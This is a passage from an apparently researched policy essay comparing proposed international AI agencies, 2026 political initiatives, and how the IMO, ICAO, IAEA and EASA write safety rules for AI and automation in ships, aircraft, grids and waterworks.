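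One of the 49, the Global AI Observatory that Mulgan and others proposed in 2023, comes fairly close to covering AI in safety-critical infrastructure. It would keep a standardised database of incidents and a registry of crucial AI systems, offer model laws and publish an annual report. If "crucial" included the software in waterworks and power grids, an investigator could look up who else was running a faulty controller. But the observatory would only collect and publish information, so it could not make anyone switch the controller off.

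*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess risks and opportunities, much as the IPCC does for climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced AI. An AI Safety Project would bring together leading researchers and give them the computing power and models they need.

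Of the proposed bodies, only the governance organisation would have an oversight role. Its precedents include ICAO, the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Monitoring could mean audits, evaluations, certificates or licences, but Ho and colleagues mark it as a "maybe" even for the goal of safe development and use. They expect that the technology may change faster than the standards and that states may see little reason to join. Trager, a co-author, and others later proposed that an international body certify countries' regulation instead of individual models.

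Ho and colleagues use "advanced" AI to mean highly capable, general-purpose systems, which excludes most of the software that controls infrastructure today. They mention that AI-written cyberweapons could threaten critical infrastructure. They warn that more capable systems will tempt people to use them where accidents could have serious global consequences, so a grid run by a frontier model would probably concern their proposed organisation. Several of the eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, whose models the organisation would oversee. Ho and colleagues do not say whether the four bodies should be new or develop from existing ones.

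Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in 2021. He modelled it on the IAEA, to promote useful AI while containing its use as a weapon and other harms. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) proposes a more modest version that would not license every model. The agency would maintain a shared evidence base, support common standards for testing, monitoring and incident reporting, help governments strengthen their regulators, and give states a trusted place to exchange information about frontier risks.

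Chesterman and Hall want a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and companies to start work without waiting for a universal treaty. They write that the United States and China would be indispensable in the long run but should not be able to delay the start. This makes the agency easier to found than most of the others. For infrastructure, its most useful functions would be monitoring and incident reporting, which suit deployed systems. But Chesterman and Hall would build on the existing network of AI institutes, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard found have no mandate to monitor systems after deployment, so someone would have to deliberately add grid and port operators to the agency's work.

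### Treaties to limit frontier AI

A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It proposes the agency with the strongest powers, the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). The treaty would limit the computing power that developers may use and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ISIA would verify compliance. Each party would have one vote in a conference, and a council of 15 would take most operational decisions. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat on the council, and the conference would elect the other ten members.

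A simple majority of the council could approve a challenge inspection, and no member would have a veto. The head of the agency could tighten certain technical limits at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. These provisions are unusually strong for an intergovernmental body, and they are a reason to doubt that the five permanent members of the Security Council would sign, since each can veto enforcement action there but would have no veto in the agency.

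ISIA's first technical divisions would track chips, verify how their owners use them, and control research. None would deal with deployed systems. A related text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), aims to keep its research restrictions narrow enough that developers can still build safe and beneficial AI for specific tasks. K-water's dosing models would presumably qualify, so they would stay legal and the agency would not examine them.

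*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to propose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) goes somewhat further, because its agency would oversee the running of AI systems as well as their training. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would negotiate the agreement first. Anyone who controls large amounts of AI hardware would report its use to the agency, and the limits it agreed with member countries would be legally binding there.

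An agency that measures computing power would miss most AI systems that run infrastructure. A model that sets the chlorine dose for a city's water can run on an ordinary server, so its mistakes would never appear in a report on large data centres. These drafts are instead meant to stop anyone from building an AI system that nobody can control, so it is sensible that they leave out waterworks.

### A framework that mentions infrastructure

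*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) comes closer to the subject. A group led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge wrote it for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The group warns that critical systems increasingly depend on AI components, and that a failure could cascade through energy, transport, finance and communications.

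One proposal is for a platform under the United Nations, with a mandate from the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat. The platform would coordinate existing bodies, set standards and have "necessary implementation and oversight authority". States would take on binding obligations gradually, through conventions. The proposal models its technical standards on those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), its peer review on the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and its emergency response on the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which require states to report outbreaks. In an emergency, countries could jointly suspend hazardous research or halt a dangerous deployment.

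The framework also divides duties between AI developers, who would build safety into the design, and companies that apply AI, which would review whether a system suits its setting and assess the risks during operation. The duties on companies that apply AI would cover the grid company in the imagined blackout, which no limit on computing power could do. For risks confined to one sector, the group would involve the international organisations already working there.

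The group credits ICAO and the IMO with "authoritative investigations of safety incidents", but national bodies normally carry these out, as Germany's BFU did after Überlingen. The framework also does not settle who could order a country to switch off the software that runs its grid, because binding duties would come only with later conventions.

| Body | What it would oversee | Main powers | Who would join | AI in infrastructure |
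|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance organisation of Ho and colleagues | Advanced general-purpose models | Standards, help for regulators, possibly audits and licences | States, possibly with other groups | Only if it uses an advanced model |
| Agency of Chesterman and Hall | AI generally, with an emphasis on frontier risks | Evidence, common standards, incident reporting | A willing coalition first, others later | Possible, but not singled out |
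| ISIA, from If Anyone Builds It | Chips, large computing clusters and research | Binding limits and challenge inspections | States that sign the treaty | No |
| Agency in *Keep the Future Human* | Computing power for training and running AI | Binding limits on computing | The United States, China and other chip-making states first | Only above a computing threshold |
| UN platform of the World Internet Conference | AI development and use | Standards, review and emergency coordination, with binding duties later | All UN members | Yes, in general terms |

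### The political calls of 2026

The United Nations General Assembly set up two institutions for AI in August 2025. The forty experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, scientists and civil society. The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, where the panel was due to present a preliminary report. The panel's first thematic brief followed on 21 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The panel resembles the commission that Ho and colleagues proposed, but the UN has nothing like their governance organisation. Neither institution can inspect a system, license it or order anyone to stop using it. The Secretary-General has separately suggested ways to finance a fund for countries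 that lack AI expertise.

The politicians and companies who called for more international oversight in 2026 were mostly thinking of frontier models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters on 13 May, hours before Presidents Trump and Xi met, that the company would support a global governance body led by the United States, with China as a member. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave more detail in the *Financial Times* at the beginning of July, proposing a "US-led international forum" of governments, independent experts and others that would set standards and analyse the risks of AI (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology.

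That offer gives states a reason to join, which Ho and colleagues had found hard to supply. It would also make OpenAI's products part of the reward for good behaviour, so the company has a commercial interest in the design. Altman cited aviation safety rules as an analogy and did not propose overseeing AI in aircraft. Chesterman and Hall objected that he had left out the United Nations. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) discusses the disagreement and that summer's meetings.

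On 21 September the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal from political leaders, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to submit models to mandatory testing before deployment and to independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model's capabilities cross certain thresholds.

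The leaders asked only that states explore creating an agency, but several news outlets reported this as a proposal to create one, including A News in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Twenty-two people from twenty countries and the European Commission signed at the launch, including the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. The United States, China, Britain and France were missing, as Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

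The two sponsors had not settled on a form either. Stubb preferred a UN body like the IAEA, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea because of the UN's involvement. Støre hoped the G7 and G20, two smaller groups of large economies, would take up the idea because they are more focused. Politico reported both remarks, which DCNews relayed in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*.

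France's president, Emmanuel Macron, followed on 9 November with the Paris Call for AI Security. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), its supporters promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, a public collection of non-sensitive results, and better early warning of serious incidents. Developers promised to build in ways to interrupt their systems. The signatories also agreed to study, but not to create, a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, which could eventually become an agency.

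In Paris, policymakers promised, among other things, to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm such as the imagined blackout, including harm that crosses borders. The aim is to protect victims and give companies legal certainty. A liability treaty could begin with a promise like this, but *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) points out that the French presidency announced neither a timetable nor sanctions. The news agency report *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* lists the signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with companies and civil society organisations. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary attended, but their countries did not sign. Britain plans to raise AI at the G20 during its 2027 presidency.

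The Bridgetown call, also from 2026, asks for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks.

None of these initiatives creates an agency or requires states to accept inspections. The incident reports that the leaders want to share could in principle include a grid failure, but the Norwegian and Finnish text concerns frontier models. The evaluations planned in Paris would concentrate on cyber attacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks. An incorrect chlorine dose from an older kind of model does not fit any of these categories.

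### Proposals made for infrastructure

Hardly anyone seems to have proposed an international agency specifically for AI that runs infrastructure. Most of the international rules and advice on the subject come from existing organisations, each working in its own field. The IMO has a code for autonomous ships, and the IAEA has published expert advice on AI in nuclear plants. The joint principles from CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven other agencies may be the closest to an international text on AI in industrial control across sectors. They are advice from national agencies to operators, and no international body checks whether anyone follows them.

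The split probably depends partly on who writes the proposals. People who worry about frontier models tend to look to arms control for a precedent, so they propose inspectors and limits on dangerous material. Engineers who put software into power plants already have safety standards, national regulators and sector agencies, so they extend those to cover AI. Neither group usually considers an AI controller that affects several sectors and several countries.

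A much broader argument, published in *The Lancet Planetary Health*, is that AI should be governed as a global commons. This suits AI that steers solar geoengineering, which would affect every country, better than it suits AI that controls a power grid. A company owns the grid controller, a government permits its use, and a failure would mostly harm a few neighbouring countries, which could make an agreement among themselves. Proposed authorities over solar geoengineering would govern the intervention itself, whatever software carried it out.

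### One new agency or stronger sector agencies

Because so little exists for infrastructure, governments that wanted to oversee AI there would have to either extend one of the proposed AI agencies or give the sector agencies a larger role. Cihon, Maas and Kemp examined this choice in general terms in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), using the history of trade, environmental and security agreements.

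They found that a central body can carry more political weight than several small ones and prevents forum shopping, in which states or companies choose whichever organisation suits them best. It also saves effort, since a small country can afford to send experts to one organisation but not to ten. The present arrangements already leave many countries out. The World Internet Conference, citing UN figures, reports that 118 UN member states took part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives, and only seven countries took part in all of them.

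However, central institutions are slow to set up and hard to change. World trade negotiations among about twenty countries took months in 1947, while the round that began in 1986, with over a hundred countries, took more than seven years. A central body also has to choose between wide membership and strict rules, because strict rules deter states from joining. Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could do better than a fragmented system, but a badly designed one could lock in its faults and be worse than having none.

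Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an essay from about the end of 2023, firmly opposes a single broad agency. He thinks the usual comparison with the IAEA fails. AI depends largely on data and algorithms, which are easier to obtain than the physical material and closely guarded expertise that nuclear energy requires. Private companies lead AI development, whereas a small number of governments dominate nuclear energy. Governments also broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous, but experts still dispute the long-term risks of AI, so an agency without a specific mandate would have trouble agreeing on what to prevent.

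Nabil points out that states disagree even on narrow questions. Five countries, including India and Russia, voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which was not binding, and eight, including China, abstained. He recommends that the UN identify problems in particular fields, set up working groups on them, and build expertise in the agencies already responsible. He does not rule out a new institution later.

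Nabil's argument is more persuasive for infrastructure than for the autonomous weapons, surveillance and economic development he discusses. The risks of a grid controller are fairly concrete, since engineers can describe the blackout they want to avoid and largely agree that it would be bad. ICAO and the IAEA also already employ people who understand the equipment. But he expects voluntary frameworks to succeed more often than binding ones, and a voluntary framework would not have helped the family in country C, who needed evidence from companies that had strong reasons to withhold it.

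Supporters of a single agency can reply that general-purpose models are used across every sector. Separate organisations for aircraft and ships make sense when aircraft and ships are different machines. If both run on the same model, each organisation would have to examine the same developer, and a fault found by one might never be reported to the other. Chesterman and Hall similarly consider national regulation necessary but too fragmented for technology, companies and harms that are all transnational.

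Sector agencies can also be slow to address problems that don't involve AI. ICAO had existed for more than half a century when gaps in its rules contributed to the mid-air collision over Überlingen.

### One model in a port, a grid and an airport

Suppose a developer in one country sells the same general-purpose model to customers in three other countries. A container port uses it to assign berths to ships, a grid operator lets it adjust power flows in closed-loop control, and an airport uses it to advise on the order of landings. The developer then releases an update that makes the model treat a missing reading as zero.

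At the port, a sensor stops transmitting, the model treats an occupied berth as empty, and an arriving ship has to turn back. On the grid, a meter stops reporting, and the model treats the line as unloaded and sends more power down it until a protection relay disconnects it. At the airport, an aircraft's signal drops out for a few seconds, and the model suggests closing the gap in the landing sequence, but a controller notices and rejects the suggestion.

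Sector agencies would handle the airport better than the port or the grid. ICAO has standards for air traffic services and accident investigation, and national authorities know how to apply them. The IMO's rules mainly concern ships, so national law and the port's own procedures would largely govern how berths are assigned. No UN agency sets and audits safety standards for electricity grids. Neighbouring operators arrange most of their coordination regionally, as those in the Western Balkans did after the incidents of 2023 and 2024.

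The larger difficulty is that each investigator would see only one odd event, and none of the three looks serious. The airport might record a poor suggestion that a controller caught. The grid operator might replace the silent meter and investigate no further. Unless somebody compared the three cases, nobody would suspect the update, and the developer's other customers would keep using it.

A single AI agency would be well placed to make that comparison, because it would already deal with the developer and would notice three reports about the same version of a model. But it might well have missed the fault beforehand, since the model could pass every general test and fail only when a particular meter in a particular plant stopped sending data. To judge how dangerous the fault was, the agency would also have to know the grid's relay settings, the port's procedures and the airport's rules on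 spacing aircraft. If it acquired all this knowledge, it would duplicate the work of ICAO and many national regulators.

A division of labour would work better than either arrangement alone. The regulator of each port, grid or airport would decide whether a model may be used there and under what limits. A small cross-sector body would record which infrastructure depends on which model, collect incident reports in one format, and warn all operators of a model when one of them found a fault. This body would be close to the agency that Chesterman and Hall describe, if that agency's incident reporting were extended to operators. It would also fit the World Internet Conference's idea of a platform that coordinates specialised organisations.

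The small body would need a right to information, and that right would be hard to obtain. Developers treat their customer lists as trade secrets. Grid operators keep the details of their control systems confidential because an attacker could use them, and a register of every grid that runs on one model would be a very attractive target. States might accept a register that held only the model's name and version and a contact at each operator, which would be enough to send out a warning.

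The faster operators adopt general-purpose models, the more urgent the need for the cross-sector body becomes. The known examples in 2026 are modest, such as California ISO's pilot for checking maintenance requests and K-water's announced collaboration with OpenAI. Single-purpose software, such as the dosing models, raises fewer questions that are beyond a specialised regulator's abilities.

A more immediate problem is that some sectors have no international agency overseeing safety. The World Health Organization publishes drinking-water quality guidelines but does not oversee treatment plants, and electricity networks have no global safety agency to strengthen. Yet K-water, in drinking water, and Swissgrid, in electricity, already let AI act without a person approving each step.

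## How international agencies write safety rules for AI

Shipping, aviation and nuclear energy already have international agencies that write safety rules. Shipping has gone furthest in adapting its rules to automation. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted a safety code for maritime autonomous surface ships, the MASS Code, which Friedman describes as the first global framework for such vessels. The code is voluntary for governments until a binding version takes effect, which the IMO plans for January 2032. By then the IMO will have worked on the subject for more than fourteen years.

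### From study to voluntary code

The IMO's safety treaties assume that a ship has a crew on board. The most important of them, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), dates from 1974. The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee took up autonomous ships in 2017. In 2018 it and the committees for legal matters and port formalities each began to study how the existing treaties could accommodate autonomous ships, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). The safety committee finished its study in 2021 and found, among other things, that states had to settle what words such as "master" and "crew" mean when nobody is on the bridge.

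In 2022 the committee planned to adopt a voluntary code in 2024 and bring a binding one into force in January 2028. It missed the 2024 date and later abandoned the 2028 one. MarineLink reported that by the summer of 2025 the committee had finished 18 chapters, leaving mainly the chapter on the human element open. The committee adopted the whole code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, and voluntary use began on 1 July, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

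IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records a warning that many developing countries lack the expertise and institutions to oversee autonomous ships. The Cook Islands asked how seafarers, particularly those from developing countries, would find other work. Another delegation wanted the preamble to stress liability, possibly including strict liability for highly autonomous ships. The adopted preamble does not mention liability, so the victims of a collision would still have to rely on other laws.

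The committee also agreed to hold an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies report how the voluntary code works in practice while the IMO prepares the binding one. But the working group ran out of time to draft a framework for this phase, so the voluntary code took effect in July with no agreed reporting format. The committee left the reporting template and the plans for a shared database to its next session, which had not met as of early December 2026. That session is due to run from 14 to 18 December, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026).

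The IMO has tried this method before, and it was slow. South Korea proposed copying the experience-building phase of the ballast water convention, which aims to stop ships from spreading invasive species in their tanks. That phase began in 2017. Delegates were expected to adopt the revised rules only at a meeting that opened on 30 November 2026, according to PortNews' *IMO chief tells delegates to deliver global greenhouse gas measure* (2026). For autonomous ships, the IMO intends to develop the binding code in 2028, little more than a year after the committee can first approve a framework for collecting evidence. The IMO can adopt the code before the experience-building phase is complete, according to *IMO MSC 111* (2026) by DNV, a classification society that inspects and certifies ships. The binding rules may therefore be based on rather little experience.

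### What the code expects of a ship

The IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. It excludes high-speed craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service, though the IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller vessels as far as practicable. A ship comes under the code only if autonomous or remotely operated technology supplements or replaces work that the crew would otherwise do, so more automation is not enough by itself. The code applies to each such function separately, so it can cover the collision-avoidance software of a ship that still has twenty people aboard. The flag state, the country where the ship is registered, decides whether the older rules are insufficient and the code is needed.

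The IMO calls the MASS Code goal-based, meaning that it sets the result and lets the designer choose the means. Prescriptive rules instead specify what a shipowner must install, as SOLAS does when it requires ships above a certain size to carry radar. The MASS Code has three steps: a goal, functional requirements and expected performance. In the chapter on navigation, the goal is safe navigation. One functional requirement under that goal is that the navigation system has a way to avoid collisions and groundings in line with the international collision regulations. To meet the expected performance, the system should change course or speed in good time, base its action on an assessment of the risk, and not create another intolerable danger while avoiding the first.

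A developer could meet these expectations with hand-written rules or a trained neural network. The code's chapter on software does not mention AI. The code also does not define "timely" in minutes or nautical miles. The company seeking approval and the flag state agree on the criteria for each ship, using the general benchmark that it should be as safe as a conventional ship.

Only the third part of the code works this way. The IMO describes the first two parts as prescriptive, and they contain most of what an inspector could check. The applicant has to describe how the ship will operate and define its operational envelope, meaning the waters, weather, traffic and communications in which it can sail safely. If the ship leaves that envelope, it should enter a fallback state that the designers have planned and tested, such as stopping or holding position. The flag state, or a classification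 society acting for it, then surveys the ship and issues a certificate.

A human master is always responsible for the ship, whatever the software is doing. The master must be on board if anybody else is, but can otherwise work from a remote operations centre on land. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment, and the next needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over. The master approves the voyage plan and every change to it. The override for the navigation system must be simple, independent of that system and able to give a person control immediately.

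This partly closes the accountability gap, because an investigator always knows who was in command. It also creates the situation Elish described, in which one person takes the blame for a system that several companies designed. Under the code, crew and remote operators should be ready at all times to take over from the software "without risk to the outcome of the task". That is hard for somebody who has watched a screen for six hours and gets an alarm seconds before a collision. The staffing chapter sets no maximum number of ships for one master, but a centre that runs several ships needs a separate staffing document for each and a watchkeeping plan that every flag state involved has approved.

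The IMO code calls a process autonomous if, under specified conditions, it can decide on an action without a human. The code also requires human oversight. Friedman, who worked from an advanced draft, sees a contradiction between the two, but they are compatible because a person can still supervise such a process. In practice, that person may not notice in time that the conditions no longer hold.

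Remote operation can also create the same three-country problem as the imagined blackout. A centre in country A could steer a ship registered in country B along the coast of country C. The code makes B responsible for certifying the centre separately for each of B's ships it runs, so B's inspectors may have to travel to A. If hackers break into the centre, the ship should be able to disconnect from it and enter a fallback state, or let a secure control station take over. The ship's systems should keep their data for at least thirty days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions, and B and accident investigators can ask for it. The family in the blackout lacked this kind of evidence. But all these provisions use the word "should", and governments can leave any of them out until at least 2032.

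### How the IMO makes a rule binding

To make the code compulsory, the IMO plans to add a chapter to SOLAS that refers to it. Under the previous version of SOLAS, from 1960, an amendment needed the express acceptance of two-thirds of the parties. Governments were slow to send in their acceptances, and none of the amendments the IMO adopted between 1966 and 1973 came into force.

The 1974 convention solved this with tacit acceptance, which treats a government's silence as agreement. The SOLAS parties meeting in the safety committee adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Governments then normally have two years to object, though the parties can shorten this period to one year. The amendment fails if, during that period, more than one-third of all parties object, or if the objecting states together have at least half of the world's merchant fleet by gross tonnage.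 Otherwise it enters into force six months later for every party except those that objected. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 103rd Session* includes a resolution that uses this procedure. Under it, amendments adopted in May 2021 would apply from January 2024 unless enough governments objected.

The second threshold gives a few countries great influence. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's tonnage, so these three and one or two others with large registries could block an amendment that every other government supported. A country with no merchant fleet would need more than fifty others to agree with it.

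The timetable for autonomous ships is tight. The IMO expects to adopt the binding code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Those eighteen months are the shortest period the ordinary procedure allows, with one year for objections and a further six months. The IMO also normally brings SOLAS amendments into force in batches every four years, in 2024, 2028 and 2032, so if the committee misses the July 2030 deadline, the code would ordinarily have to wait until 2036. In May, several delegations suggested 2036 because they considered the present schedule unrealistic. According to the IMO, the working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious but kept the target.

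Until then the code can still have some legal effect. States owe their neighbours due diligence, and a court deciding what that requires for an autonomous ship would probably consult the code, since it is the only international text on the subject. A flag state that had ignored it would need a good explanation. Insurers and ports may also ask for a certificate before any treaty makes one mandatory. None of this would help against a government that applied the code loosely, because it could interpret a word like "timely" generously and still claim to comply.

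### Aviation standards and the right to differ

The Chicago Convention of 1944, ICAO's founding treaty, lets the agency's 36-state Council adopt international standards by a two-thirds vote, so 24 governments can set a rule for all 193 members. A standard takes effect three months after the Council sends it to the member states, or later if the Council chooses, unless a majority of them (97) register their disapproval. Members seem never to have blocked a standard this way.

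A government can opt out of all or part of an ICAO standard without anyone's permission. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a state that finds it impracticable to comply, or that keeps a national rule that differs from the standard, must notify ICAO, which then informs the other members. When the Council amends a standard, a state that does not intend to follow the amendment has sixty days to give notice. An IMO member, by contrast, has to object during a fixed period before an amendment enters into force.

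States may differ from ICAO's standards, but they have to recognise each other's certificates for aircraft and pilots only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. If ICAO had a standard for AI in flight controls and a country certified aircraft below it, other countries could refuse to let those aircraft in. The one exception to the right to differ is over the high seas, where ICAO's rules of the air apply to everyone.

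ICAO has no such standard for AI. Its Assembly, in which every member state has a seat, discussed the subject in Montreal in September and October 2025, and the main step expected was a task force on AI. The Assembly could not have adopted a standard itself, because the convention gives that job to the Council. A proposal from a task force would have to go through ICAO's technical bodies, then to governments for comment, and then to the Council, which usually takes about two years from the first formal review of a draft. The Council does not appear to have adopted anything specific to AI since the Assembly met. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, is developing its own requirements.

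ICAO's experience with drones suggests that two years may be optimistic. ICAO set up a study group on unmanned aircraft in 2007, and important parts of its standards for remotely piloted aircraft were due to apply only from November 2026. Those standards assume that a human pilot controls the aircraft from the ground, so ICAO would need to do further work to cover aircraft that fly themselves.

ICAO can act faster when the problem is narrow. In November 2003, sixteen months after the collision over Überlingen, it changed its procedures to make clear that pilots should follow the warning system even if a controller tells them otherwise. By then investigators had identified the ambiguous instruction, and correcting it took only a few sentences. A standard for testing a neural network would require agreement on questions that engineers have not yet settled.

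### Advice for nuclear plants

The IAEA's safety standards bind the agency in its own operations and govern projects that it assists. Otherwise each country decides whether to write them into its law, and many do, at least in part. The Convention on Nuclear Safety binds its parties, but to general duties, such as giving the nuclear regulator enough authority and money and separating it from organisations that promote nuclear energy. Parties review each other's reports every three years, and the convention provides no penalty for a poor report.

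Some existing standards already suit AI quite well. The IAEA's requirements for the design of nuclear power plants, last revised in 2016, cover computer-based equipment in safety systems. Under these requirements, experts independent of the designer and supplier should assess the equipment. If they cannot show with high confidence that equipment for an essential safety function is reliable enough, the plant needs a different means of performing that function. The result is much like the arrangement Bye recommends, with older equipment backing up the AI, although the drafters were thinking of ordinary software.

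The IAEA's 2025 report on deploying AI in nuclear power is more specific but has less authority, because it is expert advice. A plant owner who disregards it does not have to explain why, and nobody has to tell the IAEA that a plant has installed an AI system.

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Britain, the United States and Canada published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise developers to ask first how serious the consequences would be if the AI failed, and how far it acts without a human. A program that sorts maintenance records needs little scrutiny, while one that moved control rods by itself would need a great deal. The regulators also recommend relying on established safety engineering, planning the role of the staff, and maintaining a model after installation, since the data it receives may change.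 They acknowledge that the probability of an AI component failing is hard to calculate, which is a reason to design the plant so that such a failure does little harm.

The paper creates no new requirements in any of the three countries. It sets no pass mark and prohibits no uses, and a company that wants to install AI must still satisfy each regulator under existing national law. Its main value is probably that developers can now expect similar questions in all three countries.

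Non-binding international advice can be enough for nuclear energy partly because a reactor stays in one place, where one national regulator licenses it and can inspect it at any time. Ships and aircraft constantly enter other countries, whose governments need to know whether they can rely on a foreign certificate, so states have a practical reason to accept common rules. Waterworks and power grids are more like reactors in this respect. If governments ever agreed on international rules for AI in those sectors, they would have less reason to make them binding, except where power lines cross a border.

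### Slow rules and fast software

The IMO's binding code is planned for January 2032, thirteen years and eight months after its study began in May 2018. A company that updated its navigation software every three months would release 54 versions in that time, 22 of them after the voluntary code took effect. The nature of the technology can also change. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the IMO had finished its study. In 2025, Swissgrid took only a few months to turn a tool that advised its staff into one that acts by itself.

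Defenders of goal-based rules reply that the IMO does not have to write a new rule for every software version, because a ship must avoid collisions whichever program steers it. Instead, the MASS Code requires an additional survey after a major modification. The IMO gives the example of an update that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of any software system. The shipping company must also review its description of how the ship operates whenever the software changes.

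The reply is right about the goals themselves. The expectations for collision avoidance would have made sense in 2018 and will probably still make sense in 2032. The IAEA still requires a second means of performing a safety function, and the wording of that requirement has not changed since neural networks arrived. A rule that specified a particular type of algorithm would have become outdated much sooner, as the makers of the warning system at Überlingen discovered.

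Other parts of the code may become outdated sooner. It requires software to be explainable at all stages and for all its decisions. A program built from written rules can meet this requirement easily enough, but nobody can fully explain why a large neural network turned a ship to starboard. A strict flag state could therefore refuse to certify such a network, while a lenient one could accept a general description of how the developer trained it. The requirement favours some techniques over others, although it names none. The rule that a human must always be able to take over also depends on events unfolding slowly enough for a human to follow. They usually do for cargo ships on the open sea, but less often in a crowded strait.

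The greater weakness of goal-based rules is that somebody else has to supply the details. For the construction of bulk carriers and oil tankers, the IMO sets the goals, classification societies write detailed rules for steel and welding, and IMO auditors check whether those rules meet the goals. According to DNV, one of the societies, the committee confirmed in May 2026 that the rules of fourteen societies still met the goals. The societies had generations of experience with steel hulls, but they have very little with ships that steer themselves, and the MASS Code does not provide for IMO auditors to check their detailed rules for these ships. Until comparable rules exist, two flag states can approve quite different standards of evidence under the same wording, and a shipowner can register with the less demanding one.

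The code has one safeguard against this. A certificate lapses when a ship changes its flag, and the new flag state should issue another only if fully satisfied that the ship complies. This stops an owner from carrying a lenient approval to a stricter registry, but it doesn't stop an owner from moving to a more lenient one.

So the slow timetable for writing rules matters less than it first appears, provided that flag states can keep up with the updates. If every significant update required a survey, a registry with forty autonomous ships, each receiving four such updates a year, would have to carry out 160 surveys a year on top of its routine ones. Large registries could delegate the work to classification societies, but they would still need staff who understood the results. A small maritime administration might have nobody who could judge whether a retrained model still avoids fishing boats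 at night. In practice, it would have to trust the developer's own tests or decide that most updates were too minor to need a survey.

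## How an agency could check an AI system before and during use

A small maritime administration that cannot judge a retrained model needs a method for checking it as well as more staff. Aviation has the most detailed method so far. In November 2025 EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which describes the evidence a company should provide before it uses AI in aircraft, control towers or other parts of aviation. EASA wrote it in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers only aviation, but most of the same evidence would be useful for power grids and waterworks.

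### EASA's levels of AI and the gaps in its proposal

EASA grades AI by how much the system does without a person. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) described four levels:

- Level 0 AI collects and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision.
- Level 1 AI helps a person who makes the decision.
- Level 2 AI decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it.
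- Level 3 AI works with little or no human intervention in real time.

On this scale, TenneT's GridOptions would be at Level 1. Swissgrid's autopilot would probably be at Level 2, and K-water's planned unmanned waterworks would approach Level 3.

The proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2 and two ways of learning, supervised and unsupervised. A supervised model learns from examples that come with the right answer, such as past water readings and the doses that worked. An unsupervised model finds patterns in data without such answers. EASA left reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for a later stage, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. It also postponed work on generative AI, on systems that reason from a stored body of knowledge, and on hybrids of these methods.

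K-water's dosing models learn from past data, a method the proposal covers. A controller that makes a long series of connected decisions, such as how to route power through a grid, is a more natural candidate for reinforcement learning. Such controllers would act most independently, but the proposal is least complete for them.

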